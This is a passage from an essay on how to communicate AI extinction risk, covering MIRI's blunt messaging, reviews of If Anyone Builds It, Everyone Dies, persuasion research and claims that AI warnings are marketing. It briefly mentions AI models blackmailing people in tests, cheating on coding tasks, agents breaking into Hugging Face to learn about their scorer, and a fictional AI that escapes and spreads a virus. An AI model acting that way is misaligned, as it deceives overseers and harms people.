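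Few members of the public will read a report of more than 150 pages. Alexander admits that careful argument is slow and doesn't scale, and hopes that the people it reaches, such as scientists and writers, will influence others. But evidence often changes as people pass it on. Spiegelhalter cites a study of 462 press releases from British universities, of which 40% contained exaggerated advice and 33% exaggerated claims about causes. Most of the exaggerations in the press could be traced to the releases. Researchers who want their findings on AI to reach the public intact would do well to write the short version themselves, including the headline.

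## The case for stating a strong view plainly

Some researchers think AI will probably kill everyone. The candour view is that they should say so, in about those words, and give their reasons. Its best-known defenders work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky.

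People who hold this view want to change minds. MIRI's stated objective in its 2024 communications strategy was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Supporters of the evidence view would leave that conclusion to the reader. Stating a strong view plainly differs most clearly from persuasion when a message test favors a concern other than the speaker's own. Trippenbach and colleagues, for example, found that messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction. A persuader may respond by leading with jobs, while a candid speaker who mainly fears extinction may look for clearer words but keeps talking about extinction, because she wants the audience to know what she actually thinks.

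### What MIRI gives up

In MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode* (2024), a former English teacher on the staff explains which techniques the team avoids. The team doesn't use euphemisms or academic phrasing to seem respectable, because it wants to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants. It doesn't use arguments it knows to be weak, even if they would win people over. It also avoids crowd-pleasing lines, which get in the way of critical thinking and suggest that the writer wants applause, and jabs at political opponents, which distract readers from the subject.

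MIRI also asks for an international halt that might last decades because it thinks nothing less will do. It doesn't want politicians to mistake this for a negotiating tactic, in which someone who wants modest rules demands a total ban and then settles.

MIRI gives three reasons for being so blunt. First, many other groups already build coalitions and compromise, and MIRI claims that many of their staff privately agree with it but soften the message in public. Second, it thinks audiences know when someone is manipulating them. Third, it believes politicians will pass a measure as drastic as a worldwide halt only if they understand the reasons for it. The third reason is the most convincing, at least for someone who shares MIRI's goal. A campaigner could win a labelling rule for deepfakes by talking about deepfakes, but nobody who is worried only about deepfakes will support a worldwide halt.

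MIRI expects some people to discount what it says or stop inviting it, and accepts this in the short term for the sake of a reputation for straight talk. The rules also slow the writers down so much that the former teacher calls the team's output over six months disappointing. He also worries that readers don't know the rules exist. When the team writes engagingly, readers may assume it is selling something, apply "adjustment factors for marketing-speak" and search for motives that aren't there.

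He also says that MIRI is "barely in the persuasion business at all", which is hard to reconcile with its objective. To show how plain the facts are, he writes that water flows downhill, that a large enough pile of enriched uranium will go critical, and that powerful AIs built with existing methods will pursue goals incompatible with human survival. The first two are settled physics, but experts disagree about the third, so listing them together makes the third look more certain than it is. He may well not have noticed this, which suggests that persuasive techniques are hard to give up even for someone who has decided to.

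### Does bluntness work?

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that blunt speech is also better received than cautious speech, because listeners treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest warning was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that AI systems might improve themselves until they wiped out humanity, starting in as little as three years.

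Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what the speaker thinks is the real problem, which anyone can do politely. By that standard, someone who mainly fears superintelligence is being cowardly when they say "We can all agree that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons," though the same sentence would be candid from someone who mainly fears bioweapons. He also objects when people who think the danger is substantial say that it deserves attention "even if" the chance is very small. One reader of the essay noted that most people regularly hear appeals of that form and have learned to ignore them.

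His main evidence is the response to the book before it came out. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the people they reached through loose personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, endorsed it too. Soares also reports that celebrities mostly didn't answer cold emails, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment.

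This is weaker evidence than Soares thinks. Even if the seven had been a random sample of their profession, five out of seven would fit a true share of admirers anywhere from about 29% to 96%. They weren't a random sample, and nobody sent a similar group a more cautious book for comparison. The official at the dinner already held the alarming view, so his example shows that some politicians are more alarmed than their advisers, but not that blunt speech would persuade others. Surveys at talks about the book, like one at Harvard, are similarly limited because the audience chose to come. Soares was also asking his readers to pre-order the book to get it onto the best-seller lists. He was open about that, but it gave him a reason to present the response as a success.

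### A bill that failed

Soares also cites a less successful case, SB 1047, a California bill that he says would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While his friends were helping to draft it, he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it.

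One of the drafters concluded that the advice was wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have passed. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. Senator Ted Cruz was saying that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance was saying that it would protect the big technology companies from new competitors. Soares took this to mean that politicians saw AI as an ordinary young industry and hadn't heard that anyone's life was at stake. He thinks the bill's modesty was part of the reason, since people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

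Soares admits that he and his friend each read the failure as support for what they already believed, so it couldn't settle which of them was right. His friend later said the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would accept, but added that courage working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023.

A critic of the essay asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. The critic also thought that Washington had become more receptive mostly because AI had improved, which would have helped blunt and cautious speakers alike. Soares replied that officials were already surprisingly receptive when he began meeting their staff in 2023. He also recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but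 would do more good to the public conversation, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, he and his friend had partly different goals. Politicians can still learn from a failed bill what its drafters fear, but not if the bill is vague.

### Is silence a lie?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture made a harsher, moral argument in 2023. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they define lying to include hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people. They had in mind people who privately thought that work on human-level AI should stop but publicly praised "responsible scaling policies", under which companies keep building stronger models and promise to pause if their safeguards fall behind.

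Leahy and Alfour were most concerned about how this silence affects other people. If a hundred experts favour a halt and ninety keep quiet to seem reasonable, the other ten look like extremists, and the ninety take this as proof that they were wise to keep quiet. Leahy and Alfour reported often being told that they were in the minority even within AI safety. They also held that people should be honest about grave matters even if they expect honesty to make a catastrophe more likely, which is a stronger claim than Soares's.

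Readers objected that *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* itself relied on a rhetorical trick, because it stretched the word "lying" and left the other side defending something that sounds indefensible. One gave the example of someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it might pass. That isn't dishonest unless the campaigner hides the preference for $20. Leahy and Alfour had also mistaken at least some real disagreement for cowardice. When the post was discussed on another forum, some people denied that they had been hiding anything. One thought that scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them and companies implemented them well. Another thought that scientists should call AI a catastrophic risk but that a general government pause would be bad policy.

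A commenter in the same discussion had interviewed people who work on AI policy and believed that many of them feared an AI takeover more than bioweapons but talked about bioweapons because officials would take that more seriously. These policy workers were cautious because they worried about what they called poisoning the well. If newcomers to Washington propose a licensing scheme for AI and reveal that they don't understand Congress, legislators' staff are polite to them and laugh about it afterward. When an experienced group proposes nearly the same scheme six months later, the staff already associate it with fools. The commenter thought this effect was real but worried that nearly everyone in a position to give officials a serious warning was choosing not to.

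One participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* used to complain much as Leahy and Alfour do, but became more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington. That person may have learned how politics works or may have gotten used to it. Either way, the minimum-wage example suggests a standard that most policy staff could meet. They can argue for the rule they think will pass, as long as they also say what they would ideally want.

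### A blunt book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the biggest test so far of stating a strong view plainly. It explains the claim in its title with parables. In one, gods play a game with the species they have made, and the others laugh at the god who bets on the early human brain, because humans have no claws, armour or poison. In another, a company trains a chatbot called Mink to keep users talking, and Mink ends up preferring artificial partners to people. The book is equally direct about policy, calling for international monitoring of any cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, backed by the threat of bombing data centres.

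Reviewers who shared the authors' worries disagreed about the book's style. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, admired the parables and the comparison between training an AI and human evolution, and would recommend the book to ordinary people. He disliked the long story about Sable, an AI that escapes after its makers release a consumer version, steals cryptocurrency and releases a virus that causes cancer. He thought each twist gave readers another chance to decide that it all sounds crazy. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* called the prose "unbearably smug" and the book a chore to read, but acknowledged that others found it extremely readable. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* credited Soares with turning Yudkowsky's polarising style into something a general reader could manage.

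Both Alexander and Transformer's reviewer wished the authors had said less about bombing. Alexander would have written only that countries should follow the usual playbook for arms control, which would have denied critics an easy target. *The end is nigh*, a review in The Spectator, warned that the plan could well start a nuclear war and dismissed the book as partly "third-rate sci-fi". Being explicit hurt the book's reception, but it was probably the right choice, because readers who supported the "usual playbook" and learned later that it included air strikes would have good reason to feel tricked.

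They may have been less candid about their long-term hopes. Arc's reviewer thought that, to build a broad coalition, they downplayed their transhumanism, meaning their wish for people to enhance themselves and eventually build a safe superintelligence. MIRI does state in a footnote to its strategy that never building such systems would be tragic. Someone who opposes superintelligence on principle could still finish the book without realising how much the authors' hopes differ from their own.

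Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, noted that the physicist Max Tegmark had called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the most important book of the decade, while the New York Times had likened it to Scientology. Marcus's own advice was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Blunt writing seems to have made people take sides, which helps a group looking for committed supporters more than one that needs a majority.

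### Parables and evidence

The most serious complaint is that the book states its view more plainly than its reasons. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) examined the chapter on why AI systems would end up with dangerous goals. They found a fictional dialogue of about 800 words and more than 1,400 words about Mink, but almost no research on real AI systems. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. However, readers can check the word counts.

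Barnett and colleagues did find evidence in the book's online supplement, such as models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares treat these cases as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are very human, and rare in chatbots. They also object that no observation seems able to disprove the theory, because an AI that is friendly may only have learned to act friendly. They say that by this reasoning a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and they call the method closer to theology than to science.

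Defenders answered that some dangers may appear only in systems capable enough to carry them out, so direct evidence could come too late. They added that when researchers produce a worrying result in the laboratory, critics call the set-up artificial. One argued that an AI wouldn't need alien goals to be dangerous, since a human with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness would be dangerous.

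The defenders are right that an argument can be sound before anyone has seen the outcome it predicts. But a theory about future systems is much easier to trust if it also makes risky predictions about present ones. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't settle the dispute. It was far more serious than cheating on a coding task, but the agents seem to have mainly wanted information about their scorer. Barnett and colleagues had already accepted the plausible risk that AI systems may game their tests. Candid writers could help readers by saying in advance which results would lessen their own worry.

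Collier, who worries about advanced AI herself, makes a related criticism in *More Was Possible*. She thinks the authors' certainty depends on AI jumping quickly from below human ability to far above it, leaving no time to learn from mistakes. The book gives that idea two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on such a jump. If Collier is right that they do, the book states its conclusion strongly but barely discusses the premise readers most need to examine.

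### Sounding sure and being right

Soares's point about social cues is a problem for his own side. If listeners take a danger more seriously because the speaker seems sure of it, they will do so whether or not the speaker is right. This makes confidence a symmetric weapon in Alexander's sense, even when the speaker is sincere, because sincerity is much better evidence of what someone believes than of whether the belief is true.

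Soares could answer that a speaker who is sure but sounds hesitant also misleads the audience. He isn't asking anyone to fake certainty. One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* suggested a reasonable compromise, which is to state the concern plainly but say which parts may not be obvious to the listener. The commenter finds it annoying when people treat contentious claims as obvious, and had once given a talk that came across that way.

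A sincere person can also be badly wrong. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He adds that someone can be overconfident and a serial doom-monger "and still be right". The failed forecast is a good reason to give Yudkowsky's confidence less weight, but it doesn't refute his arguments about AI. It also shows an advantage of candour, since everyone could see he was wrong because he gave a date. The title of the new book gives no date. By their own standards, the people at MIRI ought to publish their probability of extinction, but according to Astral Codex Ten they are "kind of cagey" about it, and it seems to be around 95% to 99%.

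Another critic urged MIRI to say that experts are split and humanity may well not survive, arguing that near-certainty about a theoretical question sounds crazy and gives opponents something to mock. A member of MIRI's staff replied that the institute speaks only for itself, and that it would be dishonest for people who are sure to say "we're really not sure." That is a fair answer about honesty, but MIRI could state its own estimate and then report how much lower many other experts' estimates are, losing only some of the title's force.

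Alexander noticed that moderates and MIRI each believe their own honest message is also the best public relations. Both beliefs are convenient, and nobody has compared the two messages well enough to say which belief is true. Someone who thinks honesty is a duty should be especially careful here, because it is tempting to believe that being honest won't make them less persuasive.

People can be candid without being nearly certain. One participant in the debate, who thinks the danger is real but much smaller than MIRI does, said he couldn't honestly just call for a stop, because some ways of stopping could make things much worse. He compared such a call to Iranian leftists saying only that the Shah's regime had to go. Another replied that people in this position often tell outsiders that a halt is naive and forget to mention that they would stop AI development if they could. They could be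 just as blunt as someone who is nearly certain by saying, "I think there's a one-in-four chance that this ends in disaster. I'd stop it if I could, but I'm also afraid of a badly designed ban."

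## How readers decide that a text is trying to sell them something

MIRI's former teacher worried that readers would mistake lively writing for a sales pitch and trust it less. Consumer researchers have studied that reaction since the 1990s, mostly with advertisements, and can explain fairly well how suspicion starts. They say less about when suspicion is justified, but a little probability theory helps answer that question.

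### Noticing a tactic

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) criticizes earlier theories of persuasion for ignoring what ordinary people know about it. Most adults have seen thousands of advertisements and met many salespeople, and have formed beliefs about what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to deal with them. Friestad and Wright call these beliefs persuasion knowledge, and argue that people use it to judge the seller as well as the product. In their model, buyers and sellers both actively pursue their own goals.

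The campaign copy about the Hugging Face break-in starts by announcing that 700 AI agents broke into a company, and a reader may take this for news. When she reaches the last line, an instruction to contact her representative, she recognises a campaign and guesses that the writer wants a law and perhaps new members. She first read "No human told them to" simply as a fact, but when she goes back over the text, she suspects that the writer picked it to frighten her, and she wonders what the writer left out. Friestad and Wright call this a change in meaning. She might then discount the claims, look them up or write to her representative anyway, because people can recognise persuasion without resisting it.

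Some people are quicker to suspect a motive than others. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains. The two groups rated a brand differently when the signs of manipulation were ambiguous, but much the same when the intent was obvious or when nothing hinted at it. The people who focused on gains became as wary as the others once the researchers made them suspicious. Many warnings about AI are probably ambiguous too, and a reader who has just heard that the subject is all hype is already suspicious when reading them.

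Readers also see manipulation where there is none. In three studies of consumers, people with a strong urge to make sense of events made this mistake, while people who were actually better at making sense of things made it less often. Even an honest writer therefore can't avoid some suspicion.

### From noticing to disbelieving

*Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as combining familiarity with common marketing tactics with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve by using them. These assumptions seem to weaken a message more than familiarity with the tactics does.

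The best evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 61 papers with about 279,000 respondents. The papers tested what happens when people learn that a company has paid for something that looks like ordinary content, such as a blogger's review or a product in a film. Disclosing the sponsor lowered credibility, with a correlation of −0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. If half the readers saw a disclosure and half of all readers believed the text, that correlation would mean that 43% of those who saw the disclosure believed the text, compared with 57% of the others. Disclosure had no reliable effect on people's intentions, such as whether to buy the product.

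People who recognised the content as advertising found it slightly less credible (−0.11), and the drop was larger among those who inferred an intent to persuade (−0.32). When Eisend and colleagues separated the two statistically, recognition alone was associated with slightly higher credibility. Viewers can apparently accept that a video about AI risk is part of a campaign, as long as they don't conclude that the campaigners' aims have shaped its content.

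These two figures come from only about 500 and 1,100 people. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who already finds a text hard to believe may start looking for a motive. The experiments were also about brands. A company advertising a smoothie maker obviously profits from a sale, but it is less obvious what a campaigner gains if people fear extinction, so the effect on AI-risk messages could be smaller.

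Disclosures that came after the content lowered credibility by 0.42, while the rest had almost no effect (−0.01). This fits the reader of the campaign copy, who learned only at the end that it was a campaign and had to reinterpret everything she had read. Disclosures that mentioned an intent to persuade made people much more aware of that intent, but didn't hurt credibility significantly more than disclosures that left it out. Both findings come from few results, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but they suggest that a video maker should name a sponsor like ControlAI at the start.

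Research on social media influencers is less consistent. *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) notes that most studies find that persuasion knowledge makes people like a product less, but some find no effect and others find a positive one. Disclosing a sponsor can make an influencer seem more honest. The paper also cites evidence that people are more sensitive to persuasion when the content doesn't match their reason for using a platform. Someone who opens a science channel to relax may therefore resist a campaign message that she would accept in a newspaper's opinion pages.

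### Feeling pushed

Unlike discounting, which is a judgement about evidence, reactance is closer to annoyance. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that when people feel that a message threatens their freedom to choose, they try to restore that freedom, for example by ignoring the advice.

Following Dillard and Shen's 2005 work on health messages, researchers usually measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. They may also ask whether people felt that the message threatened their freedom, since in the theory this feeling precedes reactance. Other questionnaires measure how easily a person gets angry at restrictions in general. Negative thoughts alone aren't enough to identify reactance, because a calm, careful reader who finds flaws in a weak argument has them too.

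Health campaigns almost inevitably provoke some reactance, because they tell people to give up things they enjoy. Most warnings about AI ask people to give up less. A ban on superintelligence would restrict a handful of companies, so most readers have little freedom to defend, although AI developers and people who depend on chatbots at work may feel differently. A warning is probably more likely to annoy people by telling them what to think, for instance by implying that only a fool could disagree. This is a guess based on reactance theory, which researchers developed for other subjects.

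### When discounting is rational

Readers who discount an interested source are often reasoning well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much they should discount it:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(message | true) / P(message | false)

The fraction is the probability that the source would issue the warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that it would do so if the danger weren't real. In a hypothetical example, a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. She then hears a warning from one of three people.

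| Who warns her | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful inspector | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| A committed advocate | 0.9 | 0.85 | 10.5% |
| Someone equally likely to be either | 0.85 | 0.525 | 15% |

The inspector is four times as likely to warn her if the danger is real as if it isn't, so her odds rise to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. The advocate would warn her almost regardless of whether the system is safe, so her estimate hardly changes, even if she thinks the advocate sincerely believes the warning.

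The last row shows why even a hint of salesmanship makes a warning less convincing. If the reader can't tell whether she is listening to an inspector or an advocate, her estimate drops about three-quarters of the way from the inspector's figure to the advocate's. Most false alarms come from advocates, so a warning from someone who might be one is much weaker evidence.

Adding more advocates doesn't help much. Ten advocates who reached their views independently would raise her estimate to only about 16%, while two independent inspectors would raise it to 64%. A long list of signatures on a warning is therefore strong evidence only if some of the signatories would have refused to sign if they had thought the danger was small.

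Readers can also discount too much. In this example, the advocate's warning is weak evidence for the danger, but it is still evidence, so it gives the reader no reason to become less worried. Someone who concludes that AI must be safe because a campaigner exaggerated has usually made a mistake or is reacting to feeling pushed. But if a campaigner has every reason to find the best evidence and presents only weak evidence, that suggests there may be nothing better to find.

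By the same reasoning, an admission that hurts the speaker's own case deserves a lot of weight. If a campaigner for a pause in AI development says that a frightening story about AI is false, the reader should probably believe her, because she would rarely say so if the story were true.

All of this depends on the reader's guess about the source, and that guess may be unfair. If she assumes that everyone who worries about AI would warn of danger whatever the evidence showed, she will discount a researcher who would have changed his mind if the evidence had been different. He can help her by citing times when he investigated an alarming result and reported that it was minor.

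### Arguments that readers can check

A reader doesn't need to trust someone whose work she can check. If a salesman working on commission says an ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, she can do the multiplication herself.

Evidence works similarly, with one complication. Suppose an advocate shows a reader an alarming passage in a published safety test of an AI system. She opens the report and confirms that the passage is there and means what he said. She now relies on the report rather than on him, so it no longer matters that he would have warned her anyway. Suppose also that 15% of such reports would contain an alarming passage if the danger were real, and 5% if it weren't. If she had picked one report at random and found the passage, her estimate of the chance that the danger is real would have risen from 10% to 25%.

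But the advocate didn't pick at random. If he searched 20 reports and showed her the worst, he had a 96% chance of finding at least one alarming passage if the danger is real and a 64% chance if it isn't. Knowing this, she should raise her estimate only to about 14%, even though the passage is genuine. He could fix most of this problem by telling her how many reports he read and how many contained something alarming, because three in 20 would support a different conclusion from one in 20.

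Few people have the time or knowledge to check most arguments about AI. Most theories of persuasion predict that a source's credibility matters more when people can't or won't think a message through, as Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel note in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*. Readers who also know nothing about the source can judge a text by little except how it sounds.

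### How style strikes different readers

Some readers take a rough style as a sign of honesty. One forum user was puzzled that others had voted down a casual introduction to AI risk, because he found it more credible than a professional version would have been. He thought professional prose often shows a writer trying to satisfy an organisation. He took the missing capital letters as a "costly, credible signal" of what the author really believed, since they showed that the author wasn't trying to impress an employer or a university. Another reader called the piece easily the best introduction to the subject.

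In another discussion on the same forum, a reader who thought well of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, was put off by its marketing. A job advertisement had described an imaginary ideal candidate, "Carol", who viscerally hates bureaucracy and wants to ship things fast. The reader thought it sounded like Silicon Valley, whose culture they blamed for making AI development riskier, and lost a little faith in the organisation. Others disagreed. One said the advertisement was almost no evidence about the organisation compared with its courses, funding and past work. Another said a job advertisement should put off people who wouldn't fit in. A third worried that complaints like this make people who run organisations nervous about promoting anything.

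These anecdotes show that informality can come across as sincerity in one text and as salesmanship in another. The BlueDot advertisement was also informal, but in the way start-ups are when they recruit. The anecdotes come from a few people who already spend their free time reading about AI risk, so they don't show which style the public would trust.

Dropping capital letters is also easy. The forum user found it convincing because it makes the writer look somewhat less respectable, but it stops being a good signal once marketers notice that it works. The same thing has already happened with influencers, whom companies hired because they seemed more genuine than advertisements. According to Pan and colleagues, followers increasingly see their recommendations as mere marketing tactics.

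### Which cues deserve attention

A cue helps a reader spot a sales pitch only if it is more common in sales pitches than in honest explanations. Suppose 80% of sales pitches and 60% of honest explanations are polished. Noticing polish should then multiply the reader's odds that the text is a pitch by only 1.3. If 50% of sellers but only 5% of honest writers hide their funding, finding hidden funding should multiply those odds by ten. These numbers are invented, but hidden funding is probably the stronger cue, because an honest writer has many reasons to write well and few reasons to hide who paid.

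Polish is a weak sign that a text is misleading. The ghostwritten articles that promoted hormone therapy looked like ordinary medical research, and honest charities hire good designers. Slogans and calls to action are better evidence that the writer wants something, but a writer can want something without misleading people, as a doctor does when telling a patient to stop smoking.

Missing counterarguments are better evidence of a sales pitch, because a seller has a motive to leave them out, while someone trying to explain a subject has a motive to include them. But readers notice that an objection is missing only if they already know it. Someone new to AI risk depends on the article itself for the strongest reply to its argument, and so won't notice if the writer leaves it out. Hidden funding is even harder to notice. The cues that are easiest to see, such as a slick layout or an exclamation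 mark, are therefore mostly the weakest evidence about a writer's honesty.

Removing these cues will probably have only a small effect. Reviews of experiments on message wording find that the choice between two forms usually makes little difference, with a typical correlation of about 0.10. The form that does better on average can still do worse in a particular case.

### Does teaching tactics make people cynical?

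If people discount messages when they spot a tactic, teaching them to spot tactics might make them distrust true warnings as well as false ones. One reanalysis of games that teach manipulation tactics found that players became more sceptical without getting better at telling true headlines from false ones, though a later meta-analysis did find an improvement in this ability.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested this on 749 American adults. They first catalogued the tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims, most of them false or misleading. Some participants then read about the 13 main groups of tactics and practised spotting them. One group also received a reminder that a persuasive tactic doesn't by itself make a claim false. Everyone rated seven true and 13 false claims on a scale from 1 to 7.

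The lessons didn't make people cynical. Average belief in the true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in every group, including the one that had no lesson. The lessons also didn't clearly make people more discerning. With the lesson and the reminder, the gap between belief in true and false claims grew by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance. The gap grew by 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics, where people had less knowledge to draw on.

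The reminder may matter more than this result suggests. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on two AI models playing survey respondents. After learning the tactics without the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash believed true claims less and false claims as much as before. With the reminder, it improved on both. Neither people nor the other model showed this problem, but the reminder is only one sentence long and easy to add.

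The experiment is only partly reassuring for people who warn about AI. The researchers took the true claims from news outlets and official sources, so participants mostly weren't judging true statements by campaigners trying to alarm them. In the catalogue, about 65% of the claims appealed to authority, a similar share appealed to emotion and 30% appealed to fear. The 2023 statement on extinction relied on the authority of its signatories and named a frightening outcome, so a reader who had just taken the lesson could easily find two tactics in its one sentence. Whether that should count against the statement depends on how often true warnings use the same tactics, since a warning can appeal to fear whether or not the danger is real.

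## Why AI companies' warnings are called marketing

Critics call AI companies' warnings marketing because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Readers have good reason to believe an admission that hurts the speaker's own case, and a company's warning that its product might kill people seems very damaging. The critics argue that for AI companies the damage isn't real. They have made this charge since at least 2019 against very different warnings, and it fits some much better than others.

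### A model too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a user's opening sentence with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

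*OpenAI's GPT-2* (Lowe, 2019) describes the suspicion this aroused among researchers. Journalists write more about an AI that sounds dangerous, and publicity probably brought more donations to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. The company had also given journalists access to the model. Lowe, a former intern there, admitted that outsiders couldn't know whether money and influence were OpenAI's main motives. He trusted the company because he knew many of the people involved, but few readers knew them. The announcement was also a recruitment advertisement, since it ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

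A company that withholds a model also keeps outsiders from testing whether it is dangerous. EFF, a digital-rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, and worried about companies that hint at dangers without giving evidence. OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples and said how many attempts each featured sample took, which let readers judge how well the model wrote but not how much harm it could do.

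Nine months later OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Critics now cite the warning as a false alarm. The columnist Parmy Olson writes in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that nothing happened except that people grew more curious about what OpenAI was building. The warning looks overdone because so little happened, but that is poor evidence that OpenAI didn't believe it.

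### From a signature to a product launch

The 2023 statement on extinction contained no request to stop or change anything, so the company heads who signed it could go on building AI. That makes it easy to see the statement as free advertising. But marketing can't explain all of the signatures, because academics signed it too, including Yoshua Bengio, who wasn't selling a chatbot.

The charge is stronger when a company issues a warning and announces a product together. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. According to Olson, Anthropic said the model was too dangerous for general release and let only a few vetted companies use it, including Apple and Amazon. It also offered to work with technology firms to secure their software first, and publicised this with a blog post and what she calls a slick video. Anthropic's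 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-written the GPT-2 announcement.

Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcaster that the restricted release was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering them a shelter for $100 million. The comparison partly fits, because the companies with the most to fear from Mythos were also likely customers. But Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and he had signed the extinction statement himself.

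Olson concedes that outsiders couldn't tell how far Anthropic was exaggerating without seeing the model. Still, part of Anthropic's warning was easier to check than OpenAI's in 2019, because the maker of an operating system can confirm whether a reported flaw is real.

### The researcher who left before his shares vested

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He posted on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

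According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He pointed out that he no longer gained anything by raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might rise if investors came to see AI as all-powerful, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness would be an unlikely way to raise their price.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic has long presented itself as more responsible than its competitors. Hubinger's reply damaged that image, so a marketing department would probably not have approved it.

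Jones (2026) complained in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would wipe out humanity and no evidence that it would, and that journalists repeated estimates of 10% or 20% without asking where they came from. These complaints are fair whether or not anyone stands to make money. Coxon was more careful in his Axios interview than in his posts. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as writing that neither company was acting responsibly. In the interview, he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

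Coxon gave up his shares, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not about whether AI will kill anyone.

### What danger can sell

A company that hopes to be worth a trillion dollars needs investors to believe that its product will transform the economy. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction, and that customers may conclude that such a powerful technology can handle their email. An executive who warns about that much power is more believable than one who boasts about it, because he seems to be confessing. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) adds that such talk reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, which helps those companies raise money.

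Warnings about jobs are the clearest example. Amodei said in January 2026 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. A junior accountant would take that as a threat, but her employer could take it to mean that it may soon be able to cut its wage bill. Olson contrasts such predictions with a survey of 6,000 executives, published that March, in which 90% of businesses had seen no effect of AI on employment in three years. The survey covers the past, so it can't refute a forecast about the next five years, but it makes the forecast look more like a promise to customers than a report of what is happening.

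Companies might also gain from the rules they ask for. If a law required safety tests that cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to close. Jones suspects this motive, known as regulatory capture, when AI companies call for regulation. Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), a conservative opinion column, accuses Elon Musk of this motive for supporting a slowdown.

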